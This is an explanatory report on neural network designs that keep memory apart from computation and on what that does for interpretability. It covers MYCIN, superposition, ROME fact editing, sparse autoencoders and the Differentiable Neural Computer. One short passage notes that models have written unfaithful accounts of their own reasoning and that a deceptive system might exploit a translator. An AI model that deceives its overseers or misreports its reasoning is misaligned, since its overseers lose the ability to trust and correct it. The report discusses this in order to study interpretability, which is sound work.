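# Neural networks that keep memory apart from computation, and what this does for interpretability

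## What it means to separate memory from computation, and why it might make a network clearer

A neural network separates memory from computation when it stores its facts, data or working notes outside the part that does the processing. Conventional computers have worked this way since the 1940s, so an engineer who wants to know what a program has stored can look at an address in memory. Most neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, have no such addresses, because the same numbers both store information and determine how the network uses it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what goes on inside trained networks, have to separate the two after training.

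Some designs keep memory and computation apart from the start. Their builders often had motives other than interpretability, such as a bigger memory for the same amount of computation, or facts that someone can update without retraining. Several builders also promise that people will understand the system better, but that does not follow from the separation alone. People learn little from inspecting a separate memory if they can't interpret what is stored in it.

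### Weights, hidden states and the transformer

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each stage, or layer, multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the outcome to the next layer. The multipliers are the network's weights, or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network and nudges each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights stay fixed while the network runs. A large language model has billions of weights, and no engineer chose the value of any of them.

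Language models learn by next-token prediction, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of whatever token came next in the real text. Perplexity measures how badly the predictions go. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

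A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing at random among four options. Lower perplexity is better, and better knowledge of either facts or grammar reduces it, so a lower score alone does not show which improved.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In a transformer, each token position has a hidden state, which is a vector, or list of numbers, with several thousand entries in large models. The hidden state starts as a learned vector for the token, then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer, and each part adds its output to the hidden state.

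Attention moves information between positions. From each hidden state the block computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into shares that sum to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions:

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values, and d is the length of a key. With three keys whose scaled scores are 2, 0 and 0, the first value gets about 79 per cent of the weight in the output and the other two get a little under 11 per cent each. This is a key-value lookup, which compares a query with stored keys and returns the values that go with the best matches. A dictionary in an ordinary program does the same but requires an exact match, while attention lets even poor matches contribute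 to the output. Many designs that give a network a separate store use some version of this operation, often a stricter one that returns only a few of the nearest entries.

The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the standard layout, the intermediate vector is four times as long as the hidden state. For a hidden state of length d, the feed-forward layer therefore has 8d² weights, while the four attention matrices have 4d² in total. This puts about two thirds of a block's weights in the feed-forward layer. Those weights store their content as a distributed representation, in which each item involves many units and each unit takes part in many items.

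### Kinds of memory, and what is left when one moves out

A transformer on its own has two kinds of memory. Its long-term memory is its weights, and the facts it can produce from them alone are its parametric knowledge. Its working memory is the text in its context and the hidden states it computes, all of which are lost when the run ends. A store is a third kind of memory, held outside the computing part (the core), that contains content the system can look up. It can be a database, a table of vectors or a text file, for example.

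The core's weights always hold some knowledge, including grammar, arithmetic and when to consult the store. The distinction between knowledge and skill is also not especially clear. For example, somebody has to decide whether the plural of "mouse" is a fact for the store or a piece of English that belongs in the core.

Some researchers hope the core could become quite small. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a language model that learned from only 40 billion unique tokens, few of them from sources chosen for their factual content. It still did well on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K and kept some ability on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Its developers take this as a hint that future systems could pair a "compact reasoning core" with facts held elsewhere. They have not built such a system, since HRM-Text has no retrieval or lookup memory. The result is evidence about how many facts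 a good reasoner needs, but it doesn't show whether people could understand a reasoner that had fewer.

*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) combines four memories in one system. A frozen language model supplies the parametric knowledge, and two learned memories work on hidden states and tokens respectively. A router determines how to combine these three for each token. The fourth memory, an external key-value store to which users can append facts, bypasses the router because the store may be empty during training, and the router would then learn to ignore it. The system retrieves a fact from the store for each question, and a separate gate determines whether to inject the answer. Working memory can be kept separate too. In *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026), a model learns to issue read and write commands in the middle of a calculation.

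All of these keep memory apart from the base model, but only the writable store consists of facts that a person put there. The learned memories are numbers produced by training, like the base model's weights.

### MYCIN, and what transparency looked like when people had it

The idea of separating memory from computation is older than modern neural networks. In a stored-program computer, memory holds both data and instructions, and a separate processor fetches and acts on them. Expert systems, which gave advice in a narrow field using rules from human specialists, made a similar separation in the 1970s. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes one such program as having two main parts, a knowledge base that holds facts and associations about the subject and an inference engine that applies them. Its builders wrote it in LISP partly because that language treats programs and data alike,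 so a rule could run as part of the program and also be opened in an editor as data.

MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections. Under one of its rules, an organism is probably *Neisseria* if its Gram stain is negative and its shape is round. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, a rough measure of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. The engine that applied the rules worked backwards from a goal, such as the identity of an organism. It collected the rules with conclusions about that goal and made their conditions into new goals, and the physician answered questions along the way.

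MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP. The team recalls in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that people at its weekly meetings saw that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question. Randall Davis then expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW.

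*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session with the program MYCIN. MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, lists three properties it has already established, and gives the rule that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence for the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level to the rule that uses the category to find the organism's identity. HOW moves down, to the rules or answers behind a conclusion. When the physician asks how the program established the organism's relation to oxygen, it cites rule 27 and the certainty factors. When the physician asks how it got the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and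 the number of the question.

Two features made this possible. The program kept a history tree that recorded every goal, every rule it had tried for that goal, and the reason for each failure. All the rules also drew on a library of only 60 basic functions, each with a template, so one routine could turn any rule into English. The explanation therefore came from a record of the steps the program had taken, and users didn't have to trust an account composed afterwards. When the team later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a program of this kind.

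The team also tested whether the separation held. In 1974 Bill van Melle replaced the medical knowledge with fifteen rules about a faulty car horn, which he had written from a 1975 Pontiac service manual. The engine ran them, but the test showed that it still contained some medical knowledge, when it was supposed to have none. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* reports shortcuts in the engine's code, which in places used the word "organism" as if it meant "cause".

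Other gaps were more serious. The choice of therapy did not fit easily into rules, so the team first wrote it as ordinary code, and according to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* the program could not justify its treatments as it did its diagnoses. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found more trouble when he tried to teach medical students from the rule base. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight but doesn't give the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens permanent teeth. The order of the clauses within a rule also carried a diagnostic strategy that nobody had written down. MYCIN checked for meningitis before it checked whether the infection was bacterial, and it could not explain that order. The order in which it tried the rules themselves had no meaning, since it depended on when people had typed them in.

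A user could read every rule in MYCIN and follow every step without learning why a rule was true or why the program approached a case as it did. This was so even though human experts had written the rules in their own vocabulary, an advantage few neural networks have.

### The case for trying it in neural networks

Yu (2025) argues in *ExplicitLM* that ordinary networks are opaque because their information is entangled across the weights and has no addresses. As a result, people cannot update a particular fact, check what the network has stored or understand how it reasons. Yu proposes a memory bank of about a million entries, each a string of tokens that a person can read and change. However, only 20 per cent of the design's knowledge is frozen as explicit facts, while the rest consists of "implicit patterns" that training continues to alter.

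In *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, Whitney (2016) compared an image classifier with 60 million weights to a few lines of Python. The parts of the Python program have names, narrow inputs and clear outputs, while the classifier's only obvious division is into layers. Whitney argued that splitting such a network into modules would make it far easier to interpret. He also pointed to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that can do several tasks trains on only one and gets worse at the others, because the same weights serve them all. He built a network in which a controller chooses among several small sub-networks for each input, and it was almost immune to catastrophic forgetting.

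That experiment supports the claim that separate parts allow local changes. It gives much less support to the claim about human understanding, which Whitney himself gave a reason to doubt. The best single factor for predicting share prices might blend the public mood, consumer confidence and guesses about the central bank. Such a factor could be independent of everything else in the model and still be harder to understand than three simple factors that overlap.

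Alignment researchers, who want AI systems to do what people intend, call for a more ambitious version, in which architectures are inherently interpretable from the outset. Particular modules would have particular functions, so an observer could trace an output to the region that computed it and inspect the intermediate results. People could also read the computation directly. If a system did its reasoning in a graph, for example, they could read the graph.

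The alternative is a translator, which is either a model that describes its own reasoning or a second model that reports the information in the first. A translator can be wrong, and a deceptive system might exploit it. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models wrote specious or unfaithful accounts of their own reasoning, which is one reason to treat readable reasoning text as a separate case. If the computation happens in the graph, however, any attempt at deception must also appear there.

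The proposal also includes a research method. Researchers start with a small system that people definitely understand, enlarge it a little, predict what it will learn and how quickly, and then check. This is a stricter test than finding a plausible explanation afterward, and researchers know to re-examine the theory when a prediction fails.

Advocates of this approach acknowledge that practical difficulties may rule out a perfect version. The underlying computations will probably be mathematical, so human readers will still need some translation to understand them. A system that thought in human language might lack the flexibility or precision that strong performance needs. The advocates don't yet know how much direct access is feasible. They also suspect that the training data may shape the finished system as much as the architecture does, in which case a clear design would only partly explain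 the system.

They borrow a useful distinction from philosophy between knowing what caused something and understanding how. A son whose father tells him that faulty wiring burned the house down knows the cause, but he does not understand how wiring could start a fire. Similarly, a person who sees which stored item a system used knows what led to the output, but does not understand how it did. MYCIN's tetracycline rule left its readers in the same position.

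### Five tests

The case for separating memory from computation consists of several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. This report covers them with five questions, which it also uses to assess each system. These criteria are the report's own, and the systems' builders did not agree to them.

1. Readable: can a person look at an item in the store and tell what it means? A database row with "Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw" passes, and a row of a thousand learned decimals does not.
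2. Traceable: can a person find out which items the system used for a given output, and whether they made a difference? A log shows that the model fetched the Curie row just before it wrote "Warsaw", and a different row produces a different answer.
3. Editable: does a change to one item alter what depends on it and leave the rest alone? Someone changes the birthplace in the Curie row, and the model's answers about her husband stay as they were.
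4. Exclusive: is the store the only place that holds the content? Someone deletes the Curie row, and the model can no longer produce "Warsaw" from its weights.
5. Simpler core: is the remaining core smaller and easier to analyse? Researchers can account for more of its behaviour than they can for an ordinary network of similar ability.

It matters a lot whether the separate memory is the only place where facts are stored. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common add-on, a search tool fetches documents and adds them to the input of an otherwise ordinary language model. Anyone can read and edit the documents, but as *Co-LMLM* (2026) points out, the model still keeps its factual knowledge in its parameters. Deleting a document therefore may not remove the fact, and a log of what the model fetched may not show where an answer came from, because the model could have answered from its weights.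 Co-LMLM belongs to a family of models that learn from the start of training to copy facts from an outside knowledge base instead of memorising them.

Editing one entry can require checking others, even when the entries are stored separately. MYCIN's builders wrote its rules themselves and meant each one to stand alone, but a rule's certainty factor only made sense relative to those of other rules. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes two ways of setting the certainty factor of a new rule, and the stricter one required looking at every rule with similar evidence or a similar conclusion.

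The fifth claim is the hardest to establish, because a small network isn't necessarily simple and can still be opaque. MYCIN's engine did little more than chain backwards through rules, and the team could explain that quickly to a physician who had never programmed. A transformer with its facts removed still computes as a transformer does, which is harder to explain.

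## The ordinary transformer: facts spread across shared weights

An ordinary transformer has no separate store for facts, so when it completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", the answer comes from the same weights it uses for everything else. The theory of why a network might store knowledge this way predates the transformer by about thirty years.

### Patterns instead of places

The simplest way to represent things in a network is to give each thing its own unit, so that one unit stands for chimpanzees and another for onions. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and acknowledge that it is easy to build and understand. But they argue for distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity over many shared units represents chimpanzees.

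To store a new item, the network makes very small changes to a very large number of connection strengths. All of these changes help produce the intended pattern, so their effects add up. For an unrelated pattern, some changes help and others hinder, so their effects mostly cancel out.

The effects of the weight changes don't cancel for related patterns, and this is the main attraction of spreading facts across shared weights. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. The pattern for gorillas overlaps with the pattern for chimpanzees, so the same changes make the network more likely to conclude that gorillas like onions too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections apply to the part of the pattern that all apes share, and the onion fact becomes attached to the part that distinguishes chimpanzees. A network with one unit per animal needs extra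 mechanisms to generalize and correct itself this way.

The other attraction is capacity. Hinton and colleagues work through the case of units that encode the position of a dot on a plane. If 100 units each cover their own small square, they form a 10 by 10 grid, and accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units. Now give each unit a large circle and let the circles overlap. The set of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of any circle, and larger circles mean more crossings. For n units whose zones have radius r, in a space of k dimensions,

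accuracy ∝ n · rᵏ⁻¹

In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit is less specific. This works only when few features are present at once, because crowded features activate overlapping sets of units and cannot be told apart. It also requires neighbouring features to have similar effects on the rest of the network.

A conventional computer keeps each item at an address whether or not a program is using it. In a distributed memory, a pattern exists only while it is active. The network can recreate it from the connection strengths, but each connection strength helps to hold many patterns, so no single pattern can be found in a particular place. Recall and plausible invention also come from the same process. A genuine memory is a pattern that became stable because the network learned it, while a confabulation became stable as a by-product of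 learning other things, and the system may have no way to distinguish them.

### More features than dimensions

A network that uses distributed coding can still be readable. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) gives the example of a word's vector with one direction for singular versus plural and another for male versus female. Interpretability researchers call such properties features. Their directions may not line up with individual units, but someone who knows the directions can rotate the axes to match them and read each feature separately.

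No rotation will do this if there are more features than dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word superposition for what a network does in that case, which is to store the extra features by letting their directions overlap. Their toy network squeezes a list of features x into a shorter hidden vector h and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

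ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The term b is a learned offset, which can be zero in a small example. Take three features in two dimensions. If they are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction and applies ReLU.

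| Features present (x) | Hidden vector (h) | Dot products | Reading after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | (0.75, 0.433) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, its reading is exact, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are present at full strength, each reads as half its true value. If one of the two is half as strong as the other, the weaker one reads as zero. All three at full strength cancel out, giving the same result as an empty input.

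Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 95 per cent of the inputs that contain any of them contain exactly one. If each is present half the time, only 43 per cent do.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks make this trade during training. With five common features and two dimensions, a network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it packed in more of them. A network without the ReLU never gains from packing in more. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, but the finding offers an explanation for the units researchers often see in language models that respond to several unrelated things.

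### The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

After all this, one might expect the individual pieces of a language model's weights to mean nothing to a human reader. That turns out to be too pessimistic. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, start from the resemblance between a feed-forward layer and a key-value lookup. Without its offsets, the layer computes

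FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the hidden state, f is a function such as ReLU, each row of K is a key and each row of V is a value. The hidden state serves as the query. Unlike the shares in attention, the match scores don't have to sum to 1, and the keys and values are fixed weights that don't depend on the text.

Showing that the resemblance is more than algebraic requires examining the keys. Geva and colleagues sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that matched it most strongly, and graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in lower layers mostly responded to wording, while those in upper layers mostly responded to topics. For example, one key in the first layer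 responded to text that ended in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

However, the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, so keys do not correspond neatly to single patterns. The evidence on values is weaker still. The team turned each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the one that had followed the key's best-matching text. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers they matched 3.5 per cent of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

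The entries also act together. A typical input activates between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 entries in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68 per cent of examples, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every entry, so someone who had read each entry separately would usually have guessed the layer's output wrong. The MemoryLLM paper, which presents a model whose feed-forward layers depend only on the current token, makes further criticisms.

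### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) intervened in a model's computation to find which hidden states carry a fact. Its method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt through the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every hidden state.
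2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run, at one position and one layer. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more that state matters.

The results are averages over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers proposed that the middle feed-forward layers look up facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result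 to the end of the prompt.

To test this, they tried to overwrite a fact in one feed-forward layer. The procedure, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the layer's second matrix W as a memory that maps keys to values. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it goes through these steps:

1. Find the key. ROME runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the layer's intermediate vector at the last token of the name. The result is the key k*.
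2. Find the value. It searches for an output vector v* that makes the model predict "Paris". A penalty keeps the predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower stays a tower.
3. Insert the pair by changing the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that describes how the layer's keys usually vary together. Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the fraction and gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, in proportion to how much k overlaps with k* after C corrects for the usual variation. ROME chooses the update that changes the outputs for other keys least, but when a layer has many more keys than dimensions, they can't all have zero overlap with k*, so the edit changes some of their outputs too, which is another case of interference, this time in the weights.

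The edits worked well by the standards of the time. The team built a set of false statements called CounterFact and made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. Afterwards the false answer was more probable than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer was still more probable than the new one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the layer on the new statement, cut that figure to 40.4 per cent.

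One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine, though neither claim was part of the edit. The field it gave for the physicist Robert Millikan did not change. Meng and colleagues also report that edits work in only one direction, so the association from the Space Needle to Seattle and the one from Seattle to the Space Needle need separate edits.

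### What counts as "stored here"

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing finds where a fact is stored and ROME changes it there. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a range of layers and then the success of a ROME edit at the same layers.

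The tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8 per cent. Edits to the usual layers worked even though tracing placed many of the facts well outside those layers.

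Part of this is probably a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the finding also held for other editing methods, and for other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, where tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The erasure result is the hardest to square with the idea that facts have locations, because knowing a fact's location ought to help most when deleting it.

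Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any given fact, so edits that work at several layers don't refute their account. Tracing results averaged over many facts also correctly identified the last token of the subject as the best position to edit. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing shows where hidden states carry factual information, and object only to using it to choose which weights to change. They suggest that because each layer adds to a running total, an edit in one layer can override what several others contributed. They admit this would be surprising, since arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models and short factual prompts.

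Much of the disagreement comes from the word "stored". Someone who says that layer 6 stores a fact may mean that the hidden state carries the fact at that layer, that the model would lose the fact without that layer's weights, or that changing those weights can change the answer. Causal tracing measures what hidden states carry, and a ROME edit shows that a change to the weights was enough to alter the output. Such an edit could work at any layer the information passes through, so its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited weights or that the original has been erased. To establish a location, an experimenter would have to show that damage at one place removes the fact and that similar damage elsewhere leaves it intact.

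### What an edit leaves behind

Editing one fact in a model should also update the facts that depend on it and leave others unchanged. If someone changes Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Vienna, the model should give Austria as her country of birth and Vienna as her birthplace when the prompt uses her maiden name, but it should still name Pierre as her husband. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of such cases and found that prominent editing methods often fail to update related facts. They got the best results by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, which served as a separate memory holding one sentence.

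Later papers differ somewhat on what is hardest for edited models. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), they do worst on two-step questions, such as the country of Curie's birthplace, and performance falls as the number of steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies the hardest category as logical generalisation, which requires a model to combine the edited fact with its existing chains of reasoning.

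The 1986 account of distributed memory helps to explain both halves of the problem. A change to one fact spreads to whatever has a similar pattern. This is useful for chimpanzees and gorillas, because what is true of one is often true of the other. Curie's country of birth follows logically from her birthplace, but the two may not have overlapping codes, so an edit to her birthplace may leave the country unchanged. Facts with no logical connection to the edit may also overlap with it and change. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that unwanted side effects come mainly from correlations between the model's internal vectors. Repeated edits make the problem worse. *Memory in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues, concludes that editing many facts, whether one after another or in batches, readily spreads changes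 beyond the target.

A database would not solve all of this. Changing the row for Curie's birthplace could still create a conflict with the row for her country of birth, much as adding a rule to MYCIN could upset the balance with older rules, but a person could find the other row.

### Looking for parts after training

If networks learn overlapping codes, perhaps researchers can untangle them afterwards. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of directions:

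h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, with most of the fᵢ equal to zero

Researchers then label each direction dᵢ by looking at the texts that activate it. If the dictionary is good, its entries correspond to the features that the hidden state holds in superposition, and each one is easier to name than a unit of the original network. The sum is only approximate, so some of the hidden state stays unexplained. The sum also describes the vectors that pass through the network, not the weights, which store the facts that produced those vectors.

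The extra network also may not add much. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares dictionary entries with the plain feed-forward entries that Geva and colleagues studied, and concludes that the two are almost equally interpretable. This could mean that feed-forward layers are more interpretable than expected, or that dictionaries are less so.

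In *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) look for recurring patterns of activity across groups of units, on the grounds that few units have a single meaning. They first trained a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a hidden state forward, on letter sequences that contained the chunk ABCD. The network's hidden states repeated whenever the chunk did. After sorting each unit's activity into a few levels, they could identify the input from the hidden state without error on the test data.

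In large language models, they average the hidden states across occurrences of a chosen word, such as "cheese", and keep the units whose activity stays close to the average. Disturbing such a pattern activated or suppressed the concept in the model's behaviour, so the patterns have some causal effect. Someone must choose the word in advance, and averaging may blur a word that the model represents differently in different contexts. Another method, from Wu and colleagues, groups similar hidden states into a dictionary without needing a chosen word. Both methods indicate that the model is processing cheese, but they don't reveal what it has learned about cheese.

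Parameter decomposition goes after the weights directly. It tries to write a network's weights as a sum of simpler components,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

so that the components add up to the original network and any one input needs only a few of them. In the ideal case, one component would hold a fact about Curie and another a rule of grammar, and a researcher could remove either. A related approach sorts directions in the weights by the curvature of the training loss in order to remove memorised text.

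Superposition also creates accidental connections between features. In the triangle example, the dot product of −0.5 between two directions acts like a connection between those features, although nothing in the task connects them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study these connections, called interference weights, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and consider them a central issue for reasoning about a model as a whole. Olah and colleagues say they worked on attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at its output for one particular input, mainly to avoid interference weights. A graph for one input can leave out connections that are irrelevant to it, but a general account of the network has to separate the real connections from the accidental ones.

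Other researchers ask whether trained networks already contain separate modules. In 2020, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber introduced a test that freezes a network's weights and learns a mask that switches off every weight a given task can do without. The network has separated two tasks if they need different weights, and it has reused a part if an operation shared by both tasks needs the same weights in each. They found that common networks fail to reuse parts. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find one component for each operation, since a network may have learned the same operation several times.

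Understandable features may matter more than modules. Olah argues that modules make a network with understandable features easier to follow, but can't take the place of such features. A computer program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables is far worse. This is a problem for separating memory from computation, because an outside store adds a module but does nothing directly about the hidden states in the core. The separation does fit the older theory of Hinton and colleagues, who expected different modules to handle very different kinds of things, with distributed codes inside each one.

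### Two obstacles to taking the facts out

We can apply the five tests to the feed-forward layers by treating them as the store. Their entries are partly readable. Tracing shows which hidden states carried an answer but is a poor guide to which weights to change. Editing the weights changes the intended fact, but it also changes some neighbouring facts and leaves many of the consequences unchanged. The layers fail the exclusivity test because they are part of the core, so they can't be the only place outside it that holds the facts.

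Facts are hard to move out of the network partly because each weight helps store many of them. The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million weights, and an update that changes where the model places the Space Needle alters nearly all of them slightly. No separate subset of weights holds that fact and could be removed. Deleting it therefore means adjusting weights that thousands of other facts depend on, and the formula for the edit shows that it will affect any fact with an overlapping key.

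The other obstacle is that the same weights also support skills. Among the keys that Geva and colleagues examined, some matched the wording at the end of a phrase, some matched topics, and one in the tenth layer matched text that describes one thing as part of another. All of these keys sit in the same kind of matrix, and a single key may respond to several kinds of pattern. A weight that raises the probability of "Warsaw" after Curie's name may also help to produce a place name after "was born in". If a researcher removes that weight, the model could lose both the fact and some of its grammar. Even with a complete list of the model's facts, the researcher would not know which weights the core could do without.

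## The Differentiable Neural Computer: a network with a read-write memory

A network can keep content out of its shared weights by storing it in a separate memory that it fills while it runs. Researchers published two designs of this kind in October 2014. *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* (2016) describes one of them, the Memory Network, as an early attempt to separate memory from computation explicitly. A Memory Network can read its memory but can't change it. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) proposed a network that can also write to its memory.

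The Neural Turing Machine has a controller, which is an ordinary neural network, and a memory, which is a matrix with one vector in each row. The controller's output directs read heads and write heads, which move vectors between the controller and the memory. The name refers to Alan Turing's imaginary computer with a long paper tape.

In 2016 the same laboratory, Google DeepMind, published an improved version called the Differentiable Neural Computer, or DNC. In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) argue that a network that mixes memory with computation can't add storage when a task needs more, and has trouble learning procedures that work for any values. A program that multiplies x by y works for any values because it only needs the locations of x and y.

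The DNC was built to make neural networks more capable, and interpretability came up mostly as a bonus. Jay McClelland, who had co-written the 1986 chapter on distributed representations, was one of the paper's peer reviewers. In IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Deep Mind Boosts Memory to Navigate London Underground*, he points out that people also rely on external memory, such as address books and Rolodexes. The owner of an address book can read its entries, but the DNC's training doesn't reward it for writing entries that people can read.

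### One step of operation

Gradient descent needs small changes in the weights to cause small changes in the output. Picking a single row is a discrete choice, so it provides no gradient to train on. The heads therefore act on every row at once, in different proportions. *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* describes this as "we focus everywhere, just to different extents".

At each step, the DNC does the following:

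1. The controller receives the current input and the vectors that the heads read at the previous step. It produces a provisional output and a list of settings for the heads.
2. The write head erases some of what is in the rows it focuses on and adds a new vector, or does nothing if its gate is closed.
3. The system updates a table that records the order in which it wrote to the rows.
4. The read heads return a weighted average of the rows. This contributes to the output and goes back to the controller at the next step.

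The heads can find a row by its content. The controller emits a key k and a sharpness β, and row Mᵢ receives the weight

wᵢ = exp(β · cos(k, Mᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β · cos(k, Mⱼ))

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose the memory has three rows, the key is (1, 0) and the sharpness is 10.

| Row | Cosine similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
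| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.00 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.12 |

The head returns about (0.98, 0.07), which is not in any row. This read is a blend even though an exact match is available and the sharpness is fairly high. A sharpness of 50 would cut the third row's share to about 0.005 per cent, but the formula never gives a row a weight of exactly zero.

Writing blends too. For a write weight wᵢ, an erase vector e and a new vector v, each number in row i changes as follows:

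M[i, j] ← M[i, j] · (1 − wᵢeⱼ) + wᵢvⱼ

If the head writes (0, 1) with the weights in the table and an erase vector of all ones, the first row becomes (0.12, 0.88). The third row also changes, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.70, 0.65). ROME edits caused the same kind of interference in a transformer's weights, but here the write weights show exactly which rows changed and by how much.

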